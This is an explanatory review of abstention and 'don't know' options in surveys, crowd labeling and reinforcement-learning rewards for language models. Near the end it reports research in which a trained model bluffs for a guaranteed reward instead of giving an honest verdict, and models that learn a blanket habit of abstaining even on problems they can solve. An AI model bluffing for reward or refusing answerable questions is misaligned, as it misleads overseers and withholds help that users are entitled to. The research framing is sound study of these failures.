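A refusal keeps a weak verdict out of the data, but it can also supply information if labelers refuse more often on some cases than on others. This matters most in *active learning*, where an algorithm chooses which cases to send to labelers. For example, the algorithm might have to find the boundary between harmless and harmful responses on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful). Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, show that if labelers abstain more often as cases get closer to the boundary, the algorithm can locate it from the abstentions alone.

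Their algorithm starts with the whole scale and repeatedly asks labelers about the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along. If labelers answer significantly more often at the quarter point than at the midpoint, the boundary must lie closer to the midpoint than to the quarter point, so the algorithm can rule out the first quarter of the scale. If they answer significantly more often at the three-quarter point than at the midpoint, it can rule out the last quarter. The algorithm also tests whether the labels at the outer points clearly lean one way, and acts on whichever difference becomes clear first. It then repeats the process on the remaining part of the scale.

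Using abstentions can greatly reduce the number of questions an algorithm needs to ask. Suppose at a distance d from the boundary, labelers answer a share d of the questions and are right with probability one half plus d. At a distance of 0.01, they answer one question in 100 and are right 51% of the time. According to Zhu and Nowak, detecting such a small edge takes on the order of 10,000 labels, so learning from the labels would take about a million questions. But labelers answer twice as often at a distance of 0.02 as at 0.01, and a few thousand questions are enough to detect that difference. If ε is the error allowed in placing the boundary, the number of questions in this example grows roughly as 1/ε when the algorithm uses abstentions and as 1/ε³ when it relies on labels.

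Abstentions help locate the decision boundary only if they become more frequent near it. Yan and colleagues give an example in which the boundary is at 0.3 and labelers abstain on 68% of questions everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Within that range, the algorithm can't use abstentions to find the boundary and has to rely on the noisy labels. Labelers who abstain because they lack relevant knowledge or want to finish early could easily produce a flat rate like this.

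The algorithm also must be able to ask about the same point many times and get a fresh answer each time. A project with many labelers could come close to this by asking different people, but a single labeler who can't tell whether a response is harmful probably still won't be able to a minute later.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, study the case where an abstention is permanent and still uses up one of a fixed number of questions. Their two algorithms estimate how likely the labeler is to abstain on each case while learning to classify the cases, so that they waste fewer questions. In one set of experiments, the algorithms sorted newsgroup posts into two topics, such as baseball and motorcycles, and a simulated labeler always abstained on the posts nearest the boundary between the topics.

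The new algorithms beat the standard methods only when the labeler abstained on 20–40% of the posts. At other rates, they did little better than asking about random posts. They did much better when the researchers gave them a good estimate of the labeler's abstention pattern in advance, which suggests that learning the pattern during the task used up too many of the 300 allowed questions.

All the algorithms in this experiment faced the same abstentions, and none received forced labels instead, so the experiment compares ways of coping with abstention. It doesn't show that abstention helps only when its rate is moderate. It also doesn't test Yan and colleagues' idea, because Nguyen and colleagues' method starts by assuming that abstentions and labels are independent. The method therefore uses abstentions only to predict which questions are likely to be wasted, and not as evidence that the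 boundary is near, even though this labeler abstained only near the boundary.

### Who pays for the ties?

Evaluators who compare two models often discard ties, and the number of judgments they report may then leave out some that they paid for. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out how many *decisive* judgments (those that favour one side) it takes to detect a difference between models. If the better model wins a share ½ + δ of them, an evaluator who wants a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about

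n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

decisive judgments. A model that wins 56% of the time requires about 731, and halving its edge would quadruple that. The square appears for the same reason as before, and Lee in fact uses the same measure of information as the formula for bits, in different units.

Lee applied this to 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes each. In six of the pairs, the better model's edge was 10 percentage points or less. The median edge among those six was 7.2 points, which requires 506 decisive votes to detect. Close contests were more common on BigCodeArena, where voters can run the models' code. There, 27 of 66 pairs were that close, and the median one needed 1,364 votes. Lee concludes that when an evaluation finds no clear winner, the evaluators have often collected too few judgments and shouldn't take the result as evidence that the models are equal.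 Dividing the same number of judgments differently among types of prompt doesn't help much if the difference between the models is small on every type.

All these figures exclude ties. Lee argues that this gives the best case, because discarding ties maximizes the information per judgment about which model is better. That is true of the judgments that remain, but an evaluator also has to collect the ones that are discarded. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all the well-sampled pairs and 21.1% among the close ones. At the higher rate, an evaluator needs about 641 votes to get 506 decisive ones.

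Lee also tried counting each tie as half a vote for both sides. For a pair with a smaller edge than 90% of the others, this raised the number of judgments needed from 186 to 300, which makes half-votes look expensive. However, the 186 leaves out the ties and the 300 includes them. The 300 also rests on the variance of a vote with only two outcomes, and half-votes vary less than that. If t is the share of ties, half-votes shrink the edge from δ to (1 − t)δ, but they also shrink the variance from about 1/4 to about (1 − t)/4. The number needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the edge, so it comes to

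1 / (4(1 − t)δ²)

times a constant. Dropping the ties and counting every vote paid for gives exactly the same expression. With the tie rate that Lee's figures imply, about 21%, both methods need roughly 236 votes. Dropping ties therefore has no advantage over half-votes once the evaluator counts the whole bill.

A forced choice might do better or worse than either, depending on how the voters who now answer "tie" would choose if they had to. The table uses Lee's median close pair, with an edge of 7.2 points and a tie rate of 21.1%.

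| Treatment of the undecided voters | Votes to pay for |
|---|---|
| Let them answer "tie", then drop the ties or split them | 641 |
| Force a choice; they toss a coin | 813 |
| Force a choice; they have half the usual edge | 632 |
| Force a choice; they have the usual edge | 506 |

To break even, forcing a choice would require voters who now choose "tie" to pick the better model about 53.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% for voters who have a preference. That seems achievable, and Peirce and Jastrow's zero-confidence guesses were far more accurate. But Arena doesn't ask these voters which response they lean towards, so we can't tell from its votes whether they would reach 53.4%.

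Forcing a choice also loses the record of who was undecided, a drawback the table leaves out. In Lee's data, the tie rate rises as the models get closer (a correlation of −0.575 with the size of the edge), so ties may help to show that two models are nearly equal, much as abstentions help to locate a boundary. But Lee's main analysis has only six close pairs, and Tang and colleagues found almost no such pattern in a much larger set of arena votes. A form could record both the tie and the forced guess by offering "tie" and then asking anyone who chooses it which response they would pick if they had to, though voters would take a little longer to fill it in.

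## What do people do when offered a “don't know” option?

Some people answer "don't know" when a survey question offers that option, but give an opinion when it doesn't. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied these people in the 1970s and called them "floaters". Survey researchers still disagree about what floaters are thinking when they respond, which determines how useful the extra opinions from a forced choice are.

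According to one account, floaters have no opinion. *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse. In the 1960s, Converse noticed that people who answered the same questions more than once often changed their answers, while the totals hardly moved. Real changes of mind would have had to cancel out almost perfectly, so he concluded that many people were essentially answering at random. If that is right, a "don't know" option keeps random answers out of the data.

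The other account comes from Jon Krosnick, who applied the idea of satisficing to surveys in 1991. Answering a question properly means understanding it, recalling what one knows, forming a judgment and matching that judgment to an answer on the form. A mild satisficer hurries through these steps, while a strong one skips the recall or the judgment. "Don't know" suits someone who wants to skip them. On this view, many floaters have an opinion or could form one, so the researcher loses real answers by offering the option.

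Both accounts predict that more people will say "don't know" when the option is offered, and that people who know little about the subject will do so most often. They differ on what happens when the researcher removes the option. If floaters have no opinion, the answers should become less stable and the results should move towards 50–50. If floaters do have opinions, the researcher should get more answers of the same quality.

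### The case against offering it

Krosnick and colleagues (2002) provide the most influential evidence for leaving the option out. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, they analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. "No opinion" was most popular among people who had little education, answered in secret rather than aloud, or put little effort into answering. People also chose it more often late in the survey. To measure data quality, the researchers checked whether answers were consistent over time and whether they changed when the question was deliberately changed, as real opinions should. Leaving the option out made neither measure worse.

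Some of this evidence fits both accounts. People with less education may have fewer opinions on policy, and people who are embarrassed to admit ignorance aloud may admit it in secret. The effect of a question's position is harder to attribute to a lack of opinions. Someone with no view on a subject at the end of an interview would have had none at the start, so unless the later questions were harder, the rise in "don't know" answers suggests fatigue.

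The finding on quality needs some care, because floaters are a minority and can lower the average only a little. Suppose 80% of people with real opinions give the same answer twice, and that removing the "don't know" option adds floaters who make up 15% of the sample and choose between two answers at random. Overall consistency would fall only to 75.5%. An experiment would need about 1,800 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that drop.

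Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, report that many survey organisations have followed Krosnick's advice. However, studies disagree on whether an explicit "don't know" option affects data quality. The review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* lists four studies that found an effect and four that did not.

### A newer test

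Krosnick and colleagues used face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. Elkjær and Wlezien ran their experiment online, which is closer to how labelers work. They asked 4,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and randomly gave half of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could also skip a question.

People without a "don't know" option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions, while people with the option declined to answer 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. The rate was 38.5% on the estate tax, 20% on capital gains tax and between 6% and 13% on the other issues. A designer who leaves out a "don't know" option because labelers can always skip a case may therefore get results close to those of a forced choice.

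People who gave an opinion despite having a "don't know" option were more confident than people without the option, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as support for the first account, because satisficing theory doesn't predict it. But people are probably most tempted to skip the work of answering when their opinion is weak, which would produce the same pattern. On the estate tax, average confidence was 3.0 on a four-point scale without the option and 3.39 with it. If the option didn't change how sure the remaining people were, those who would have chosen "don't know" must have averaged about 2.4 without it, between "not very sure" and "fairly sure". That seems closer to a weak opinion than to none, and earlier evidence on guesses suggests that weak judgments often contain information.

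The option changed the overall balance of opinion little. Among people who took a side, it moved support an average of one percentage point away from 50–50, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The largest shift was three points, on COVID vaccine mandates (p = 0.04). But even if the option had no effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance of seeing at least one result that strong across eight questions.

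The effect was much larger for the 18% of respondents who correctly answered at most one of five factual questions about politics. When they had to choose, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With a "don't know" option, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it. The option also moved their answers by 7 points on abortion and by about 6 on an infrastructure bill. On both issues, it changed whether the least or the best informed people appeared more supportive. The best informed people's answers hardly changed on these issues. But on three of the eight questions, the least informed group's answers did not move in the predicted direction.

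From these shifts, Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" answered at random when they had to choose, while the rest had a preference. The estimate is 73% for the least informed group and 4% for the best informed. They assume that people who have a preference but say "don't know" hold the same views on average as people who answer. The shifts are also partly noise, so the figures are very rough. Still, the contrast between the groups suggests that Converse was right about some floaters and Krosnick about others.

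The estate tax figures also raise the possibility that people without a view may lean one way when they have to answer, instead of choosing at random. In the least informed group, 56% said "don't know" when they could. If all of them had tossed a coin when forced to answer, support for keeping the tax would have risen by about six points, but it rose by ten. The difference is within the margin of error.

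### Opinions about things that don't exist

Andersen and colleagues tested this more directly by including organisations they had made up, which nobody could have a real opinion of. They asked 1,288 people in Germany whether their view of each of 14 organisations, six of them invented, was mostly positive or mostly negative. A random half of the respondents saw a "don't know" button. The others could decline only by clicking "continue" without answering, and the researchers did not point this out.

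The last column of the table estimates what share of the extra opinions people gave without the button was positive. The estimates come from comparing the two groups and are rounded to the nearest 5% because the published percentages are whole numbers.

| Invented organisation | Gave an opinion, no button | Gave an opinion, with button | Extra opinions that were positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% | 90% |
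| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% | 90% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% | 65% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% | 50% |
| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 40% | 8% | 60% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% | 65% |

The button cut the average share of invented opinions from about 66% to 30%. This is strong evidence that some people without an opinion will say so if the form gives them a clear way to. Not everyone without an opinion did so, though, since most people still gave one on the Environmental Court.

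The extra opinions were evenly split only for the German Nuclear Forum, whose name suggests a divisive subject. Where a name sounded benevolent, nearly all the extra opinions were positive. People apparently based their answers on the name. Earlier researchers had seen something similar with an obscure "Agricultural Trade Act", which about two thirds of respondents supported. Some of these researchers concluded that people work hard to guess what an unfamiliar question means.

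The response times don't fit the idea that people work hard to answer. People took about three seconds on average, and those who answered faster gave more invented opinions. For a given person, the chance of an invented opinion fell by about one percentage point with each extra second. Andersen and colleagues conclude that inventing an opinion is a form of satisficing. The effect is small, though, and some of the slower respondents may have been looking for a way to decline.

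If they are right, removing the "don't know" button doesn't stop satisficing. People who want to finish quickly press the button if there is one, and otherwise answer from whatever cue is easiest to use. Relying on a cue does more damage in a labeling project, because the data don't show it and many labelers may follow the same cue. Labelers who can't check a technical answer might favour the longer or more confident one, and a bias they share doesn't average out.

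The experiment also limits what one can conclude from the American respondents' reluctance to skip questions. Without a "don't know" button, between 15% and 61% of the Germans skipped the question, depending on the invented organisation. People may be more willing to leave a question blank when they have never heard of its subject than when it is about a real policy they feel they should know about.

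### Hiding in the middle

People who don't want to admit ignorance can also choose a neutral answer. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, call such an answer a "face-saving don't know". In 2008, interviewers asked 3,113 people in Britain about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Each person answered one question on a five-point scale with a middle answer such as "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied". The interviewers then asked everyone who chose the middle answer what they meant by it.

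Only 13% to 25% of these people, depending on the question, said they had an opinion that was "right in the middle". Most of the others said they didn't really have one. After also classifying the answers people gave in their own words, the researchers found that between three quarters and nine tenths of the neutral answers came from people who had no opinion.

Among people without an opinion, those with a university degree had two to three times the odds of choosing the middle option rather than saying "don't know", compared with people who had no qualifications. Interest in politics or science had a similar effect on two of the three questions. These results make laziness an unlikely explanation. Sturgis and colleagues suggest that educated and interested people feel they ought to have a view and are embarrassed to admit they don't.

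Adding "don't know" to the list of answers did little to stop people from choosing the middle one. In a second survey of 2,084 people, the share who chose the middle on the European Commission was 25% without the option and 24% with it. On genetically modified food, it was 28% without the option and 25% with it. "Don't know" answers about the Commission rose from 24% to 31%, but the additional ones came from people who would otherwise have taken a side.

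These were subjects on which the researchers expected many people to have no view, so the problem is probably smaller on familiar ones. The follow-up question may also have exaggerated the problem, because "I don't really have an opinion" is an easy way to end a conversation. Interviewers asked it only of people who had chosen the middle answer, so nobody knows how many of those who answered "fairly satisfied" would also have said they had no opinion.

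Labelers can also use a "tie" button to hide that they don't know. An expert who can't follow a proof may find "about the same" less embarrassing than "can't tell", especially if a supervisor reads the results. The reward model is then trained to score the two responses as equally good. Sturgis and colleagues recommend asking a follow-up question, which takes time but separates real ties from hidden "don't know" answers. They also suggest that a better label for the middle answer might help. In a comparison, "equally good" would be less ambiguous than "no preference".

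### Forced to take a side

The people in these surveys mostly lacked knowledge, but a labeler may understand both options and still be torn between them. *Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies of how consumers' judgments change when a form has no neutral answer. Without one, people tended to favour whichever option was better on the more important attribute, and they became more averse to risk. The change was larger for options with strong good and bad features than for options that were average in every respect. The size of these effects also depended on how much people enjoyed thinking and how well they tolerated ambiguity.

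Forced answers from ambivalent people therefore lean in a particular direction, so treating them as random would misrepresent them. Whether the lean is a problem depends on what the developer wants. Suppose one response is accurate but curt, and the other is friendly but contains a small error. If torn labelers must choose and most pick the accurate one, the developer learns something about their priorities that neutral answers would not have shown. But the data will also make the preference look more clear-cut than it was. The shift towards caution is harder to defend, since it might lead labelers to prefer a bland response over a better one that takes a position.

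When people can decline to choose, they don't do so at random. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, found across seven studies that consumers' decisions to put off a choice depended on how much the alternatives differed in attractiveness. Making the same alternatives seem more alike could change those decisions. This supports the assumption, used by some active learning algorithms, that abstentions cluster near a boundary. It also means that a labeler may press "can't tell" when two responses are nearly equal, even though "tie" would be more informative.

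### From survey respondents to labelers

Differences between surveys and labeling tasks could make labelers choose "can't tell" more or less often than survey respondents do. Survey respondents give each opinion once, and no answer is wrong, while labelers may judge hundreds of cases, many with a right answer, for pay and under quality checks. If people choose "no opinion" more towards the end of an interview, labelers may well choose "can't tell" more after several hours. But checks against known answers make careless abstentions easier to catch, and payment rules can make them more or less attractive.

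The order and layout of questions affect labelers much as they affect survey respondents. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people labeled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They found offensive language in 40.0% of the tweets when they answered both questions on one screen, compared with 33.8% in another arrangement.

Elkjær and Wlezien mention earlier work in which a "don't know" option let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration. In content moderation, a labeler who finds a racist joke harmless might likewise choose "can't tell" to avoid saying so, and the labels would then overstate how widely people agree that such jokes are harmful.

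On questions with a right answer, a "don't know" option can hide partial knowledge. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option* gives the example of someone who can rule out one or two answers to a multiple-choice question but can't decide between the rest. A labeler who has to say which of five rules a response breaks may be in the same position, and a "don't know" answer wouldn't record which rules they had ruled out.

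Requiring labelers to explain each abstention, in order to discourage satisficing, could backfire. Andersen and colleagues note that people may invent opinions partly because they expect "don't know" to lead to further questions. If "can't tell" opens a compulsory comment box and "A" doesn't, guessing is the quicker way to finish. Recording how long labelers take may be a less intrusive check. *Cascading Biases* (2022), for example, looks for satisficing among people who write reading-comprehension questions by measuring how long they take and how much they type.

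Few studies directly test a "don't know" option on people who label data. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, focus mainly on using the option to buy accurate labels at a lower total cost.

The most informative experiment is in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023). The researchers paid 254 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to say which of two images contained more dots. One image always had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. Each worker judged 40 pairs with a "not sure" option and 40 without it, in random order. After the researchers excluded 19 unreliable workers, the totals were as follows.

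| Answer | Forced choice | With "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6,695 | 6,092 |
| Wrong | 2,637 | 2,309 |
| Not sure | – | 931 |

The workers chose "don't know" only 10% of the time, and only 14% of the time on the hardest pairs (300 dots against 302), where forced answers were right just 55% of the time. They used it more sensibly than at random, choosing it about twice as often on the hardest quarter of the pairs as on the easiest quarter.

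The option hardly improved accuracy, because the guesses it replaced would have been fairly good. Workers were right on 71.7% of all pairs when they had to choose, and on 72.5% of the pairs they decided when they could say "not sure". Forced choice produced 603 more right answers and 328 more wrong ones, so about 65% of the guesses that "not sure" replaced were right. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, because this estimate comes from comparing two noisy totals.

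Jenadeleh and colleagues nevertheless favour the "not sure" option. They counted each "not sure" as half right and half wrong and fitted the standard curve relating accuracy to the difference in dots. The curve fitted better than it did under forced choice, and the workers' accuracy tracked the true differences more closely (a rank correlation of 0.87 instead of 0.83). Some of this improvement is to be expected because half-credits vary less than guesses. The estimate of the smallest noticeable difference didn't become more precise, and it rose from 25.2 to 27.1 dots. Giving half credit to guesses that would have been right 65% of the time makes people look less perceptive than they are, which may explain part of the rise.

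Workers also rated the task as slightly less mentally demanding when they had the option, with a median of 75 out of 100 compared with 77.5 under forced choice. Ratings of overall workload didn't differ significantly.

Torre, Nakayama and colleagues (2019), in *Producing knowledge by admitting ignorance*, studied volunteers rather than paid workers. The 94 volunteers had five seconds per image to decide whether an object in a polluted New York canal threatened the environment. They answered "I don't know" 10.6% of the time. The researchers then simulated a system that keeps showing an image to new volunteers until enough of them agree. When the system required close agreement, counting "I don't know" as a separate answer when measuring agreement made the final labels more accurate, though the system finished fewer images. When the requirement was looser, counting "I don't know" this way made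 the labels less accurate.

These results show that abstentions can help identify difficult images, but they provide little evidence about forced choice because nobody in the experiment had to choose. Torre and colleagues simulated forced answers by replacing each "I don't know" with a random label. The dot experiment suggests that real guesses would have been more accurate than random labels, and the invented organisations suggest that they might have favoured one label.

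In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 online workers whether an image showed each possible digit, and let them answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". On average, 14% of the workers who saw an ordinary handwritten digit answered "unsure" at least once, compared with 42% for computer-generated digits that included many ambiguous ones. Pavlovic and colleagues state that an "unsure" option doesn't encourage satisficing (giving an easy answer to save effort), but they rely on other research for this and had no comparison group without the option.

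All three experiments used images that people can take in within seconds, so declining saved the workers very little effort. Comparing two long chatbot responses can take several minutes, and a labeler who presses "can't tell" after the first paragraph saves most of that time. Satisficing could be a much bigger problem in these comparisons than it was with the dots.

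## What payments and rewards make people and models abstain honestly?

An "unsure" button doesn't help much if guessing earns more than pressing it. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. A judge whose best answer has probability p of being right can expect to earn p − λ(1 − p) by giving it, so answering beats abstaining only when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With no penalty for errors, λ is 0 and guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A penalty of 1 makes abstaining the better choice below 50% confidence, a penalty of 4 below 80%, and a penalty of 9 below 90%. This is Chow's rule again, except that the designer now sets how much a person or model gives up by abstaining.

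Only the differences between the three payoffs matter. Adding λ to each and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and T for an abstention, where T is the threshold λ/(1 + λ). A designer who can't fine people for errors can therefore pay them for abstaining instead.

With only two possible answers, abstaining never improves the expected score unless T is above 50%, which means a penalty above 1. Several of the rules below use exactly 50%, so they don't reward abstaining in two-answer cases.

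### Double or nothing

Crowdwork platforms let employers pay bonuses but not impose fines. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, propose a bonus that works within this limit. The employer hides a few test questions with known answers among the real ones, and the bonus depends only on those:

- A right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T.
- A skip leaves it unchanged.
- A wrong answer reduces it to zero.

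With T = 1/2, three test questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer. Three right answers earn 80 cents, two right answers and a skip earn 40, and two right answers and an error earn nothing. Answering with confidence p multiplies the expected bonus by p/T, so it raises the expected bonus exactly when p is above T. Workers don't know which questions are tests, so they should apply this standard to every question.

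For a choice between responses A and B, T has to be higher. At T = 3/4, the bonus starts at 33.75 cents and grows by a third with each right answer, to 45, 60 and 80 cents.

Wiping out the whole bonus for one error looks harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no milder rule will do if the employer wants two things. Workers must earn the most by answering above T and skipping below it, and someone who gets every attempted test question wrong must earn only the minimum. To see why, take two test questions and a minimum of zero. A worker who is exactly T sure of an answer has to be indifferent between giving it and skipping, so

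pay for a skip = T × pay for a right answer + (1 − T) × pay for a wrong answer,

whatever happened on the other question. A worker who gets one question wrong and skips the other earns zero, because the only attempted answer was wrong. The right-hand side must then be zero too. Since pay can't be negative, a worker with one wrong and one right answer also earns zero.

The proof assumes that workers know how sure they are, that their confidence on one question is independent of their confidence on another, and that they maximize their average earnings. It also assumes that every question has one right answer.

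A gentler alternative adds up the pay for each test question. A right answer earns a full share, a skip earns T of a share, and an error earns nothing. People still earn the most on average by being honest, but this rule pays far more to those who do no work. The table gives the expected bonus in cents for questions with two options, with T = 3/4 and a maximum of 80 cents.

| Rule | Skips everything | Guesses everything at random | Answers everything, 95% accurate |
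|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, any number of test questions | 60 | 40 | 76 |
| Multiplying, 3 test questions | 34 | 10 | 69 |
| Multiplying, 10 test questions | 4.5 | 0.1 | 48 |

More test questions make it less profitable to skip everything, which matters if labelers use "can't tell" to save effort. But they also make good workers' bonuses depend more on luck. With ten test questions, someone who is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of earning no bonus.

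A cautious worker may then skip questions that the employer would like answered. With three test questions, a worker who is 80% sure of each can expect to earn 41 cents by answering them all and 34 cents by skipping them all, but answering carries a 49% chance of earning nothing. Shah and Zhou reply that crowdworkers complete tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so their earnings soon average out. Earnings average out less for a specialist who reviews a few long responses for a larger fee.

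Shah and Zhou show that an employer who wants workers to admit when they don't know an answer must pay something even to those who skip every question. If skipping everything paid nothing, a worker who wasn't confident about any question would have nothing to lose by guessing.

Shah and Zhou tried the rule in nine tasks on Mechanical Turk, from image annotation to speech recognition. In each task, 35 workers had to answer every question for a fixed sum per right answer, 35 could skip under the multiplying rule, and 35 could also choose between levels of confidence under an extended version of it. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at about the same total cost or less. In the five multiple-choice tasks, they also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers. Skipping usually reduced the errors in the final labels, often by half or more, even though fewer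 people voted on each question.

These results are encouraging, but the workers who could skip were also paid under a different rule, so the experiment can't separate the effect of skipping from the effect of payment. Shah and Zhou call the experiment preliminary. They doubt that people fully understand a payment rule they see in only a few tasks, for small sums, and they don't expect moderate changes in the amounts to make much difference.

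### When there is no answer key

Ding and Zhou suggest a simpler rule that doesn't need test questions to set the payment. A worker earns T for answering "unsure", 1 for a label that matches the final aggregated label, and 0 for a label that doesn't.

This rule is flawed because it pays workers for agreeing with the majority rather than for being right. Suppose the majority of the other workers is right 85% of the time and errors are independent. A worker who is 80% sure has a 71% chance of matching the majority, so if T is 75%, that worker would earn more on average by pressing "unsure". Answering would earn more only if the worker were at least about 86% sure. The incentive gets worse when workers share a bias. If most people pick the longer response, someone who notices that it is wrong earns more by picking it too. On divided cases, the rule also pays people with minority views to hide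 them.

Ding and Zhou's main concern is when an "unsure" option saves money at all, since the employer pays for abstentions that produce no label. If everyone answers and the average worker is right with probability μ, the number of workers needed for an accurate majority vote grows roughly as 1/(2μ − 1)². If only workers with an accuracy of at least T answer, and they make up a share η of the crowd, it grows as

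1 / (η(2T − 1)²).

With an average accuracy of 60% and a threshold of 80%, these come to 25 and 2.8/η. The option therefore saves money if more than about 11% of workers clear the threshold, and wastes it otherwise. This comparison ignores constant factors and assumes that labels and abstentions earn equal pay and that the workers who feel confident are the accurate ones. Ding and Zhou's simulations support the general idea, but they don't test the payment rule because the simulated workers were honest by design.

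### Letting people tick several answers

In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) let workers tick every answer they think possible, which captures the partial knowledge that an "unsure" button loses. In their example, one worker believes that an animal is a cheetah or a leopard, and another that it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each could choose only one answer, they might pick "leopard" and "jaguar", but when they can tick both possibilities, "cheetah" wins with two votes.

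No payment rule can guarantee that workers will tick exactly the answers they consider possible. Such a rule would have to give a worker who is certain of "cheetah" strictly higher expected pay for ticking it alone than for also ticking "leopard". It would also have to give higher expected pay for ticking both if the worker thought "leopard" had any chance, however small. But expected pay changes continuously with the worker's belief, so a small enough chance of "leopard" can't change which choice pays more.

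To get around this, Shah and colleagues assume that workers don't hold such fine-grained beliefs, and instead give each answer either no chance of being right or a chance greater than some known value ρ. The best rule then cuts the bonus by a fraction ρ for each wrong answer ticked on the test questions, and pays no bonus if the worker fails to tick the right answer on any of them. They prove that no other rule under which honesty pays best gives as little to someone who ticks everything. With ρ at 10% and a maximum bonus of 80 cents, a worker who ticks all the right answers and one wrong one gets 72 cents, and one who also ticks a second wrong answer gets about 65.

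When there are only two answers, ticking both is the same as pressing "can't tell" for a payment of T = 1 − ρ. With more answers, the rule also shows which ones the worker has ruled out. But it assumes that only one answer is correct, so it does not reward a worker for reporting that two answers are both reasonable, even though a *response set* often contains two such answers.

### The +1, 0, −1 reward

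Developers can apply the same arithmetic to language models by replacing money with reward during training. TruthRL normally gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fixes the threshold for answering at 50% confidence.

Most of the runs discussed here use a training algorithm called GRPO. The model responds to the same question several times, often eight, and training reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. The reward for abstaining therefore affects training only if at least one response in the group abstains. If all eight responses are attempts to answer, the model learns which answers are better, but nothing about whether it should have abstained. This may partly explain why, in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining hardly changed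 how often the models answered.

Pan and colleagues try to strengthen the training signal on very hard and very easy questions. They estimate p from the share of right answers among the attempts in each group, then add 1 − 2p to the training signal for abstentions. If the model makes six attempts and one is right, abstentions gain about 0.67. If five are right, they lose about 0.67. The threshold stays at p = 50%, where the adjustment is zero, but the model gets a stronger signal to abstain below it and to answer above it.

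The benefit of the adjusted method is uncertain. It beat the plain reward on 17 of 31 datasets, hardly more than chance would give, and each figure comes from a single training run. The score combines how many abstentions were warranted with how many unanswerable questions the model declined.

### When a penalty stops a model from answering

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the effect of raising the penalty for errors. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on grade-school mathematics with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers to the training problems were correct. By the threshold formula, answering and abstaining are equally good at that accuracy when λ is 2.34, so they chose penalties above and below this value. The last column shows how often the model abstained on 500 new problems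 after 100 training steps, compared with 2% before training.

| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Runs | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on all the problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training. A model that followed the threshold formula on each problem would have kept answering those. At the lower penalties, the models made the opposite mistake and still answered most of the problems they usually got wrong.

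So the models learned something closer to a general habit of answering or abstaining than a separate decision for each problem, and their average accuracy determined which habit they learned. Bottman and Oblomkov found a likely mechanism on a different task, in which a model judged whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. Before reinforcement learning, a training step based on one problem shifted the model's verdict on other problems almost equally. If abstention works the same way, training a model to abstain on hard problems will also make it more likely to abstain on easy ones.

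Raising the penalty past the critical value was not enough to make the model stop answering. With a penalty of 2.9, abstaining was the better choice at first, but the model's accuracy rose past the required 75% within 40 steps, and answering became the better choice from then on. The "race" in the title is between accuracy reaching the threshold and the model ceasing to answer. In the runs with a penalty of 9.4, accuracy rose to 80% and 77%, well short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering.

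In the run at 2.9, the model also abstained somewhat selectively, on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the others. But this is one run of one small model, and the more general pattern rests on only six runs.

One precaution is to start with a low penalty and raise it as accuracy improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tested such a schedule on the rule-based task, where a model could either bluff for a guaranteed reward or attempt a proof that was rewarded only if valid. A model that first trained with a generous reward for valid proofs gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time after the reward became harsher. Without that preparation, the share fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. They did not test the schedule on abstention.

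### Penalising needless abstention

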